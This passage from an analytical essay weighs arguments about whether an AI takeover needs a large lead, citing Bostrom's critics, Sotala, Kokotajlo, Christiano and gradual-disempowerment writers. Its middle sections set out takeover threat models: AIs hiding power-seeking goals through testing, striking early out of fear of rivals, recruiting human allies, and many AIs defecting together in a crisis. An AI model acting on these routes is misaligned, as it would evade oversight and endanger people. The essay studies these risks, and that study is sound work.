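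This reply is fair, but it does not establish that there would be a single winner. Yudkowsky's examples show that a small technical step can have a large effect, but not how many projects could take that step at about the same time.

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky both estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put it below 4 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores. The result counts in Yudkowsky's favour on the pace of progress. But two competing companies reached that standard within days of each other, as someone who expects capability to spread evenly would predict.

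Christiano always accepted that a sudden takeoff was possible. He saw about a 30 per cent chance that output would double in one year with no four-year doubling before it, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of something like the more extreme world Yudkowsky imagines. Even by his estimates, Bostrom's scenario is likely enough to deserve serious attention.

Economists have another reason to expect output to rise slowly. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Tasks depend on each other, so those that only people can do limit the benefits of automating the rest. Jones, a Stanford economist who began working for Anthropic after finishing the article, thinks annual growth could eventually exceed 5 per cent if AI removed nearly all the weak links. At 5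 per cent, output would double in about 14 years.

Weak links make it harder for one project to outgrow the world, because the project also has to wait for slow suppliers. But they support Yudkowsky's doubts about economic statistics. If output lags far behind what AI can do, the economy might look fairly normal when a dangerous system arrives, and Christiano's four-year doubling would not come in time to serve as a warning.

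By late 2026 Christiano was publicly warning about how fast AI was advancing. Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, cites Christiano's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a warning that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continued. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, links to the interview when describing the belief that automated AI research will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person.

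These warnings are about AI's lead over humanity, and someone can share them while expecting many companies to reach superintelligence together. They still matter for one project's lead over its rivals, because Christiano made an exception for very fast change in 2014. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) describes a debate in San Francisco almost entirely about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down. Answering those questions would not settle how many projects would take part in an explosion.

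### Superhuman services without a single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions the assumption that superintelligence would be an agent. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation and engineering design. A translation service might contain more knowledge of history and chemistry than any person has and use all of it to translate one document, with no aim beyond that.

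Some services would develop other services. As AI took over more AI research, progress could accelerate without any system redesigning itself. The feedback loop that Bostrom places inside one machine would then operate across a whole industry, with people still choosing what to build.

Many writers on AI safety had assumed that a large enough collection of capable systems would behave as one powerful agent. Drexler calls the case for this "extraordinarily weak". A customer can put the same question to two competing services, or ask one to find faults in the other's plan, which is impossible with only one agent. Some services could not conspire even if it would benefit them, because a program that always returns the same output for the same input cannot negotiate or adapt to a partner.

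Bostrom argues that an AI's parts need not have interests of their own, which is a good reason to expect unity within one project. But Drexler's services would work for many owners with different aims. Grace made the same distinction in her notes. The copies of an AI could together be worth more than all human work and still give nobody a strategic advantage if different people controlled them. Separate owners are weaker protection if the copies share a goal that none of the owners chose.

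Drexler also distinguishes Bostrom's superpowers, which depend on having no close rival, from what he calls "supercapabilities". These are abilities that are enormous by present standards, whether or not others share them, and any superintelligence would have them.

Drexler thinks a prepared world could live with superintelligent agents that did not share its values. People could use AI services to simulate attacks and design defences, and install them with a large margin of safety before any hostile agent appeared. They would also have to watch anyone who might be gathering dangerous equipment. The plan depends on powerful governments agreeing to it and having time to carry it out, and Drexler admits that his sketch raises more questions than it answers.

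He also concedes much of Bostrom's point about leads. Automated AI research could open a large gap between the top two competitors, and strong abilities in areas such as hacking or strategy could then be decisive. If the best research tools were private and improved rapidly, they could concentrate ability in one organisation. The services model explains how superintelligence could exist without a dominant agent, but it does not predict that ability will be evenly spread.

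*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, considers his ideas important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions. One objection is that some customers will want agents. An owner interested only in making money might prefer an AI that can pursue any opportunity with almost no supervision, and a set of limited services would not provide that. Four years after his report, Drexler still thought its general model fitted AI development quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

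### The whole economy as the superintelligence

This view is compatible with collective superintelligence, because an economy full of AI services would be an example of it. Speed and quality superintelligence could be products in that economy, such as a design service that does a year's engineering in an hour or a mathematics service that produces ideas no person could have. Many people would be able to buy these products, and several companies might make them.

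If capability spreads evenly, the leading project's AI could far surpass humanity while staying only slightly ahead of its rivals. Suppose all the world's AI systems together are 100 times as capable as the humanity of 2014, and the leading project has 5 per cent of that total. Its AI is five times as capable as the humanity of 2014, well above Bostrom's civilisation baseline, but the other AIs combined are 19 times as capable as the leader's.

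Grace raised the possibility that the leader could overcome those odds without a sudden jump, by growing faster than everyone else for long enough. If its ability doubled every six months while the others' doubled every nine, it would equal all of them combined after a little over six years. But it would have to keep its methods from spreading the whole time. If within a year or two rivals could buy or copy what made it faster, they would grow as fast as it did, and it would still be heavily outnumbered.

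Hanson acknowledged in 2008 that some contests have had a single winner. The form of life that all known organisms share seems to have eliminated all trace of any others. He thought the results of farming and industry were much less lopsided mainly because information had become harder to keep from competitors, and he took this as a good sign for the future. An AI that could keep its discoveries secret would remove his main reason for optimism.

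## The case that more intelligence need not bring more power

Even an AI that kept all its discoveries secret would still have to turn them into control over people. Some critics accept that machines may become far more intelligent than humanity but doubt that this would let them dominate us. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised this objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), soon after *Superintelligence* came out. He praised the book's early chapters as the best survey of their subject he had seen, but rejected the idea that a machine could easily defeat "the united efforts of eight billion people" just by being very intelligent.

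### Elephants, mice and people

Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects the relation of a superintelligence to people to be like that of people to mice, but Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse and can trample it, but elephants don't control what happens to mice.

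Bostrom's comparison of humans with elephants gives a partial answer, because he attributes human abilities to the quality of human thinking rather than to brain size. But evolution enlarged and reorganised many kinds of brain, and only one of them gained anything like human power. Without knowing what was special about that one, nobody can be confident that the next improvement in intelligence will have a similar effect.

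The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered Davis in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. It argues that Bostrom is interested in intelligence as the ability to solve practical problems and shape the future. It adds that his argument does not require a machine to be omnipotent, since humans have many limitations and still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees.

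If "intelligence" means this practical ability, more of it brings more power almost by definition. But a machine might not gain the ability in every area that matters. An AI could write far better software than anyone else and be only slightly better at achieving its goals. MIRI lists among the main questions for Bostrom's argument whether an AI that rapidly became better at programming would also improve at skills such as strategy and persuasion.

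MIRI also replies that machines could differ from people much more than elephants differ from mice. No animal thinks a million times faster than another, and evolution would have had trouble producing one that did. We can therefore infer little from the history of animal brains about what a machine that fast could do. This is a good answer to Davis, but it also weakens Bostrom's comparison between people and gorillas, which relies on the same history.

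### What saved time is worth

Davis thinks speed in particular adds little, because "all that running faster does is to save you time". A machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can do everything the faster one can if it has ten times as long, so a speed superintelligence has an advantage only when time is short. Bostrom largely agrees, since he argues that very different systems could achieve the same things in unlimited time.

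Time is short whenever an opponent is also acting. A chess player who takes ten minutes to find moves that the opponent finds in one may play just as well, but will lose on the clock. If a company needs a week to repair a flaw in its software, a human attacker who needs a month to find a way to exploit it is too late, but an attacker who thinks at 10,000 times human speed has more than 190 years of subjective time. In a research race, saving a few months could determine who gets a new weapon first.

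MIRI calculates that an AI running at a million times human speed could do 250,000 years of intellectual work in three months. MIRI compares this with sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted. That person might well become the most powerful in the world.

But the time traveller arrives with equipment that other people have already built and tested, while a fast mind has only had time to think. It might have designed a better machine, but would still have to build the machine and discover which of its assumptions were wrong. MIRI concedes in a footnote that if a breakthrough required a huge particle accelerator, building it might take longer than the thinking. The AI's progress would then be easier to monitor.

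### When the world sets the pace

Suppose a project takes ten years, half of them spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, deliveries and permits. Unlimited thinking speed removes five years of thought and leaves five years of waiting, so the project takes half as long. More generally, if w is the share of time spent waiting and thinking becomes s times as fast, the project takes

w + (1 − w)/s

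of its original time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to the ten-year project.

| Share of time spent waiting | Time needed at 10 times human speed | Time needed at 10,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | About 9 hours |
| 1 per cent | 13 months | 37 days |
| 50 per cent | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 90 per cent | 9.1 years | 9 years |

A speed superintelligence would therefore be much further ahead of people in mathematics and programming, which involve little waiting, than in medicine, which involves a lot. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, gives the example of clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

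A fast mind could also spend less time waiting for experimental results. If it chose its experiments so well that it needed only a fifth as many, it would wait one year instead of five. It could run experiments at the same time if it had enough equipment, or replace some of them with simulations. But it still couldn't find out in a month whether a treatment keeps patients alive for five years.

Laws and institutions would slow down an attack by a hostile AI less than they slow down ordinary uses of AI. For example, drug developers run long trials partly because regulators require evidence that a drug is safe, but an AI trying to seize power would not seek approval. It would still have to wait for factories, shipments and human helpers.

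Physical delays also make a short lead over rivals less valuable. Suppose the leading project needs two years of construction before its AI's designs give it military superiority, and a rival reaches superintelligence six months after the leader does. By then the leader has finished only a quarter of the construction. Its lead would be decisive only if it could stop the rival by some means that required little construction, such as hacking.

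### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the most developed recent version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They predict that people and organisations will remain in control, and consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

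Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Bostrom mainly about whether greater capability brings greater power. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume a more capable AI will be more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think its power also depends on who uses it, where they deploy it and what limits they impose.

Electricity illustrates the delay they expect. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The large benefits came after they had rearranged whole factories around electric power, which took 40 years. In software, Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of an engineer's work before AI. If AI did that third instantly, the other two-thirds would still take as long as before, so the whole job would be only 1.5 times as fast.

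In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI cannot remove external limits by redesigning itself. They write that many such limits are "and should be" external, so they are recommending a policy as well as making a prediction. Companies and governments would remove some of those limits by giving AI systems control of money, laboratories and weapons. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI spreads slowly through safety-critical work but rejects the view that it is just another tool.

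Narayanan updated the argument in July 2026 in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. The 2025 guide had described AI researchers as nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In the keynote, Narayanan accepted that a company could achieve it in the lab, and he defended his framework as applying "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. But he denied that self-improvement would automatically produce humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence. He had become more open to rapid gains in capability, but still expected them to turn into power slowly.

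He also reported that AI agents had become much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Unreliability would seriously handicap a takeover. If a plan has twenty steps and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has a 36 per cent chance. But developers can make AI more reliable, so this limit may not last as long as those set by construction or medical trials.

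### Tasks that leave little room for improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can surpass people at most real-world tasks as completely as it has at chess. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a quality superintelligence would have a smaller advantage in strategy and social manipulation, two of Bostrom's six superpowers.

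Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so human brains are unlikely to be the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on training, data and tools than on biology. They argue that someone from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent, although human brains have changed little since then. They add that better AI would also give people better tools, so the relevant contest is between AI acting alone and people using AI.

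People would do well in that contest only if they could keep up. An AI running at 10,000 times human speed does almost a week of human thinking in every minute its operator spends reading a report. An AI also doesn't have to be an exceptional persuader to gain influence. It could hold a million conversations at once, and it could pay its helpers so that working for it was in their interest.

Weather is a clearer case of a hard limit, because small differences in the atmosphere grow so quickly that no intelligence could predict the weather precisely a year ahead. Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks have similar limits. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objects that people also cope with weather by preparing for whatever happens. A good pinball player keeps the ball where they can control it. An AI might likewise do better than people in an unpredictable situation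 without predicting it any better.

Even a superintelligence cannot win from some positions. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* describes a superintelligent chess player with only a king and pawns, which even an inexperienced human with a full set of pieces could beat. People likewise start with control of the armies, factories and power stations. But unlike the chess player, the AI in Bostrom's takeover scenario can wait until it has more resources before it moves against people. Its initial weakness protects them only if they notice what it is doing or refuse to give it computers, money and helpers.

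### Culture as the source of human power

Like Hanson, a participant in *Superintelligence 8* thought that human dominance might come more from shared culture than from general intelligence. If sharing knowledge made humans powerful, a machine's ability to share knowledge might matter more than its individual intelligence.

Another participant argued that people 20,000 years ago were closer to chimpanzees in what they could do than to people with modern technology. Someone objected that Palaeolithic humans, unlike chimpanzees, had already spread across the planet. The reply was that stone tools, clothing and fire had been enough for that. People learn to make all three from each other, so even this early success depended partly on culture.

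Some difference between human and ape brains must still have made such learning possible. Candidates include the ability to understand symbols, which the anthropologist Terrence Deacon favours, and the ability to share goals and intentions with others, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasises. This second ability helps a group work together more than it helps one person think alone.

If culture explains most of the human advantage, human history is better evidence for collective superintelligence than for quality superintelligence. Gorillas lost control of their future to a species with thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, not to one exceptionally intelligent individual. A single superior mind would not automatically have a comparable advantage over people, because people already have that knowledge and are still adding to it.

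However, machines could be much better than people at accumulating culture, because copies of an AI could directly share what they learned. A large group of copies might build up knowledge faster than humanity does and keep it to themselves. They would still lack some practical knowledge that people have never written down, and Narayanan lists this gap as an obstacle to using AI in medicine and law.

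### How large the gap could be

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that machines could surpass people by an enormous margin. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the fact that transistors are much faster than neurons. Even if a machine needed a thousand consecutive transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, it could think 10,000 times as fast as a person.

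Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an estimate of what is physically possible with 2025 hardware, not as a design for simulating a brain. The estimate leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that required well over a thousand more steps in series. It covers how fast a machine could think, not how much hardware it would need, so it does not show that such a mind would be affordable. They also expect advantages from copying, shared experience and better thinking, but do not quantify them.

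Their estimate is a good reply to anyone who doubts that machines could be much faster than people, but Davis doubts that greater speed would bring a comparable increase in power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that small advantages in science, technology and planning have often let one group dominate another. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains did not differ significantly from those of the people they conquered.

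The example shows that a group can win without better brains. But the Spaniards' ships and steel came from centuries of knowledge and practical experience, so the example also supports the argument from culture. An AI could gain a similar advantage quickly if the main obstacle were a shortage of good ideas. If it also had to build things, test them and learn from failures, thinking 10,000 times as fast would speed up its progress by less than that.

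## The case that takeover needs no large lead

Most of Bostrom's critics have argued that one of his two gaps is smaller than he claimed. Several writers on AI risk accept much of this criticism but still expect an outcome nearly as bad as the one he feared. They think an AI could do terrible damage, or people could lose control of their future, without any system getting far ahead.

### A lower threshold

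Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, made this case in a 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. He thought writers had focused too much on one story, in which a research group builds a superintelligence that escapes and takes over the world. Every added detail makes such a story less likely. A disjunctive argument lists several things that could go wrong, any one of which would be enough for disaster.

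In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), his summary of the chapter, Sotala explains that superintelligence worries people because it would include the abilities needed for a takeover, so an AI with only those abilities would worry them just as much. He calls these abilities crucial capabilities and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. The skill an AI would need in biological warfare, for example, depends on the strength of the world's defences. Some disasters need no superhuman ability, since a person who controls a nuclear arsenal can already start a world war.

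He also replaces Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage with a major strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A risk is catastrophic in this sense if it could do serious damage worldwide and kill at least ten million people, or about one person in 800 today. An AI could have such an advantage without being able to dominate anyone, and it might even destroy itself in its attack.

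The lower threshold supports a weaker conclusion, because Bostrom's catastrophe is permanent, while the survivors of a disaster that killed ten million people could still change how they built AI. Sotala replies that such a disaster might weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so that the next out-of-control AI would do more damage. That could happen, but a disaster might also frighten governments into controlling AI much more strictly.

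Rivals make an early attack more likely. Bostrom expects an AI with bad goals to wait until it is sure of winning, but waiting is risky if another AI might move first. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of success today and would have a 60 per cent chance in a year if no rival interfered. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will ruin its plans before then, waiting leaves it with a 6 per cent chance, so it should attack now. People would then face more attacks, but by weaker AIs that they might be able to contain.

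Sotala combines these possibilities into four example scenarios.

| Scenario | AIs | Advantage | How the AI gets its freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classic takeover | One | Decisive | It improves itself and escapes |
| Is humanity feeling lucky? | One | Decisive | It officially only advises a company, which follows its advice |
| The wars of the desperate AIs | Many | Major | They escape early because they fear more capable rivals |
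| The gradual takeover | Many | Major | People hand over decisions because it is profitable |

Only the classic takeover requires an intelligence explosion. Without one, a single AI might still take over with a small lead, many AIs might turn on people together, or people might give up control so gradually that no takeover happens.

### One AI with a small lead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts for the sake of argument Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no single project could dominate, but Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one could.

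Kokotajlo applies chess ratings, in which a 400-point advantage gives a player about a 90 per cent chance of winning, to military strength. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, and notes that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years. He concludes that at several times in the past 300 years, a country thirty years ahead of all others could have conquered them. If AI makes everything change 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years should be enough.

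Kokotajlo also answers the objection that a single project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project publishes some discoveries and keeps others secret. Every project can use the published discoveries, so the project with the most secret ones can use the most in total, even if it produces only a small part of the world's research.

The leader would have to keep its secrets for several years. Kokotajlo argues that spying would not speed up as much as research, because the spies and employees would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thinks a whole economy leaks much more than an AI company does. If other countries formed a coalition to share their research, he would count the coalition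 as another project, which might win.

His numbers are less favourable than he suggests. In his example, a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he compares to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If the world were changing 10 to 100 times as fast as it did then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. It would reach the thirty-year threshold only if change were at least 60 times as fast.

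Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose each project finds ten ideas a year and the leader has thirty that nobody else has, so its nearest rival is three years behind. If all research becomes ten times faster, the rival can find thirty ideas in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

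A lead shrinks in calendar time as general progress accelerates, but the original argument assumed that a lead of up to three years, which is common among technology companies, would last while everything sped up. In the example, the leader starts ahead by three years' worth of progress at the old speed and is still ahead by only that much afterwards, far less than the thirty years that Kokotajlo thought necessary.

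He compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which represents public research, the time between them shrinks. The earlier calculation with two projects following the falling-resistance model has no equivalent of the wind because neither project learns anything from the other. The leader therefore stays six months ahead, and the gap in ability becomes enormous.

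Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough in a fast-changing world and that such leads are common. But he now thought that keeping a three-year lead throughout the transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. When a reader said that his main claim survived, he answered that the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", at least where many projects shared in the progress. He made an exception for a company that did about 30 per cent of the important research from the start. He added that a company would not have to defeat a government if it could gain control of it, for instance by lobbying.

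Even without the mistake, the argument would not have shown that a small advantage over rivals is enough for takeover. The lead is small in months, but it has to equal about thirty years of industrial progress, which is a huge difference in ability.

### What the conquistadors had

The Spanish conquests suggest more directly that a modest advantage might be enough. *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, also by Kokotajlo, adds the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. By 1513 Afonso had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, although Portugal had no obvious technological lead over India, China or the Middle East. Kokotajlo attributes the three men's success partly to technology and partly to skill in strategy and diplomacy. They had learned from earlier conquests, while the people they attacked had never dealt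 with anyone like them. He infers that an AI with a similar advantage in cunning and experience might take over without inventing any new weapon.

Critics again objected that disease explains much of the Spaniards' success. Kokotajlo thinks epidemics could have reduced the strength of the Aztecs and Incas by 90 per cent at most, which would still have left the Spaniards vastly outnumbered. But a state that loses most of its people may also lose its rulers, commanders and ability to organise a defence, so its power could fall much further than its population. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three histories of the period. Afonso had no epidemic to help him, but he had excellent ships and was seizing ports rather than whole empires.

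Local allies are another problem for the comparison. They made up about 98 per cent of Cortés's army, so a large coalition defeated the Aztecs, and the Spaniards ended up in charge of it. Robert Clive also relied on local help in 1757, when he won the Battle of Plassey in Bengal for the East India Company after persuading the ruler's army commander to change sides. These cases are still worrying, because they suggest that people could supply the strength an AI lacked. But if several AIs were about equally skilled, a government that one of them tried to recruit could ask another for advice, whereas Cortés's allies had no independent expert on Spain to tell them what he was likely to do next.

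The conquests therefore support the claim that an AI with only a modest lead over humanity could defeat people, but they give little reason to think it could do so without a lead over its rivals. They suggest a limited kind of quality superintelligence, an AI that is better than people at strategy and persuasion even if it is ordinary at other things. Speed would help it plan, but its human allies would still act at human speed. A collective with poor strategic judgement would be badly suited to taking over this way.

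### Many AIs turning together

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways of losing control, and in one of them many AIs stop obeying people at about the same time. Developers train AI by keeping whatever behaviour scores well. An AI that wants influence for its own sake will also score well, because good work is a way to get more responsibility. Testing may not remove such AIs, for the same reason as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

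At first these AIs make themselves useful, and society comes to depend on them for running businesses, enforcing the law and fighting wars. Then a shock occurs, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few AIs stop doing their jobs, which makes the crisis worse and gives other AIs less reason to keep cooperating. Christiano calls the result a correlated automation failure. People could not recover because they could no longer manage without the AIs.

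The AIs need not have planned together. Bank customers can empty a bank in a day without coordinating, because each has reason to withdraw money once others start to. After finding the mistake in his earlier argument, Kokotajlo came to regard a version of this scenario as perhaps the most plausible catastrophe. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes it as a coup in which powerful AIs form a new coalition and replace the old order with one they prefer.

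Some readers thought Christiano was describing a gentler kind of failure, with no armed takeover. One commenter on the essay objected that by then every army that mattered would consist of robots, and that if those robots obeyed the AIs, even a united humanity could not win back control.

In this scenario, no AI needs a lead over the others, but the AIs together need a large lead over people, or people must at least depend on AI so much that they cannot switch it off. The AIs would be a collective superintelligence, and no single member has to be smarter than a good human expert. Enough of the AIs also have to turn against people. If half of them remained loyal, people would have powerful help, so the scenario depends heavily on whether AIs, and especially copies of one AI, would cooperate with each other.

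Another commenter suggested that AIs might even merge by combining their goals. A merged AI would not have the disagreements that make large companies inefficient, so a country that allowed mergers could outcompete one that banned them. If a single AI ended up running that country's economy, it might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, so a world that began with no leader could still become the one Bostrom fears.

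### Losing control without a takeover

The other half of *What failure looks like* describes a failure that involves no crisis and doesn't require power-seeking AI. Christiano notes that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. For example, it can find the best way to reduce reported crime more easily than the best way to prevent crime. Powerful AI would widen this difference. Companies might increase their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces might make people feel safe by hiding their failures. People would correct some of these problems until the system became too complicated for them to understand. They might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

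*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a related argument in more detail. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work, workers would lose most of their share of national income. A government that taxed AI companies instead of citizens would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

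Competition would make this hard to resist. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one where AI made the decisions faster. People might ask the government to protect them, but the companies that profited from AI could use their wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

The process could look like prosperity for a long time. If people's incomes grew by 2 per cent a year while the whole economy grew by 10 per cent, after fifty years people would earn 2.7 times as much, but their share of the economy would have fallen to about a fortieth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe an absolute form, in which AIs bid up the price of land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

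This argument doesn't depend on Bostrom's premise about conflicting goals. Even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked, competition between the owners could still push people out of every important decision. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that methods for aligning individual AIs would not be enough.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity* that such accounts include the processes that make matters worse but omit those that would slow the decline. He expects serious social conflict, perhaps even before the most advanced AI arrives, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. This is a reasonable objection to any confident forecast of a smooth decline, but both accounts do consider resistance. Christiano expects popular movements for reform and thinks some countries may slow AI down and then fall behind economically and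 militarily. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest if countries can coordinate, so that resisting does not put a country at a disadvantage.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligence causes sudden harm that starts with one system and spreads almost everywhere at once. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms start with many systems, spread through particular parts of society and gradually weaken it until some event makes it collapse.

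In her example, set in 2040, no single AI is superintelligent and none is trying to take over. Manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and insecure household devices have already damaged trust and stability when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh's account requires less of AI than the others, but it also makes it harder to show that a collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid and its economic effects showed. Interconnection could make a collapse global, but it doesn't explain why survivors could never rebuild. In Bostrom's argument, a superintelligence prevents recovery, but Kasirzadeh's account may include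 nothing that would.

Neither kind of gradual failure requires one AI to be ahead of the others. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to be better or cheaper than people at almost everything, but the AI economy as a whole can have that advantage over humanity. Such an economy resembles collective superintelligence, although an enormous supply of cheap AI workers with roughly human ability might be enough. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes doesn't require any of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence.

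### Whether the conclusion outlived its premise

Some critics have noticed that people still warn of an AI catastrophe, but for different reasons. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, compares *Superintelligence* with the later work of Christiano and Grace. By his account, Bostrom's argument relied on a sudden jump in AI ability that would give one system a decisive strategic advantage, rule out learning by trial and error, and make a treacherous turn likely. Christiano and Grace dropped the jump but continued to warn about AI with the wrong goals. Adamczewski found their arguments less detailed than Bostrom's and thought they seemed undecided about whether the harms would be existential. A reader who summarized his essay observed, in effect, that a decisive strategic advantage depends on a lead over rivals, while the newer arguments depend on AI's lead over humanity.

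Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar complaint in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He had entered the field after finding *Superintelligence* convincing. By 2020 he put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic arguments below 10 per cent, and had cut his estimate of the risk of an existential accident roughly tenfold. He had more sympathy for some of the newer arguments, but they mostly consisted of "a couple of blog posts", which he thought too little to justify spending millions of dollars or asking many people to change careers.

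Garfinkel compared Bostrom's argument to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption. The theorem is unproven until someone finds a way to replace the assumption or do without it, but it might still be true. Garfinkel therefore did not conclude that the risk was imaginary.

Christiano was already arguing against a single winner in 2014, so the charge of keeping the conclusion and changing the premise doesn't fit him well. It fits Kokotajlo better, since he gave up his own argument for a decisive advantage and moved to one of Christiano's scenarios. But changing one's reasons is a fault only if one chooses the new ones to save the conclusion. Researchers can also find several separate arguments for the same danger. Bales (2025), for example, regards his own account and Kasirzadeh's as complementary because they draw on different evidence. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*,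 Christiano said he could remove almost any single factor from his account and some risk would remain.

Several routes to disaster can add up to a large risk even if each is unlikely. If three independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 27 per cent. If the three always occur together, it is 10 per cent. The routes described here are somewhere in between. A takeover by one AI and a revolt by many both require AIs with the wrong goals, so a reliable way to give AIs good goals would prevent both.

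Gradual disempowerment depends less on Bostrom's argument, since it could happen even if every AI obeyed its owner. Kulveit and colleagues also defend it at much greater length than the blog posts Garfinkel complained about. Still, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a notable lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how today's AI could become a threat to humanity, and this criticism partly applies to Kulveit and colleagues. They describe the pressures in detail, but they are much less clear about how quickly people would lose influence and at what point they could no longer recover it.

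## What current AI systems show about speed, numbers and quality

Some writers on AI risk expect an AI's speed or number of copies to make up for any weakness in its thinking. Others expect many copies of one AI to act together against people. No AI system of 2025 or 2026 is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but these systems provide some evidence about both expectations.

Most of this evidence concerns agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps. A developer can run thousands of agents on one model. They have the same training, but each has its own instructions and record of the task so far.

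### Dividing the work

Bostrom's account predicts that a collective will do best on work that divides into parts and have little advantage where each step depends on the last. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) provide a good test of this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams had a coordinator, some discussed the task as equals, and some did both. In the rest, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with.

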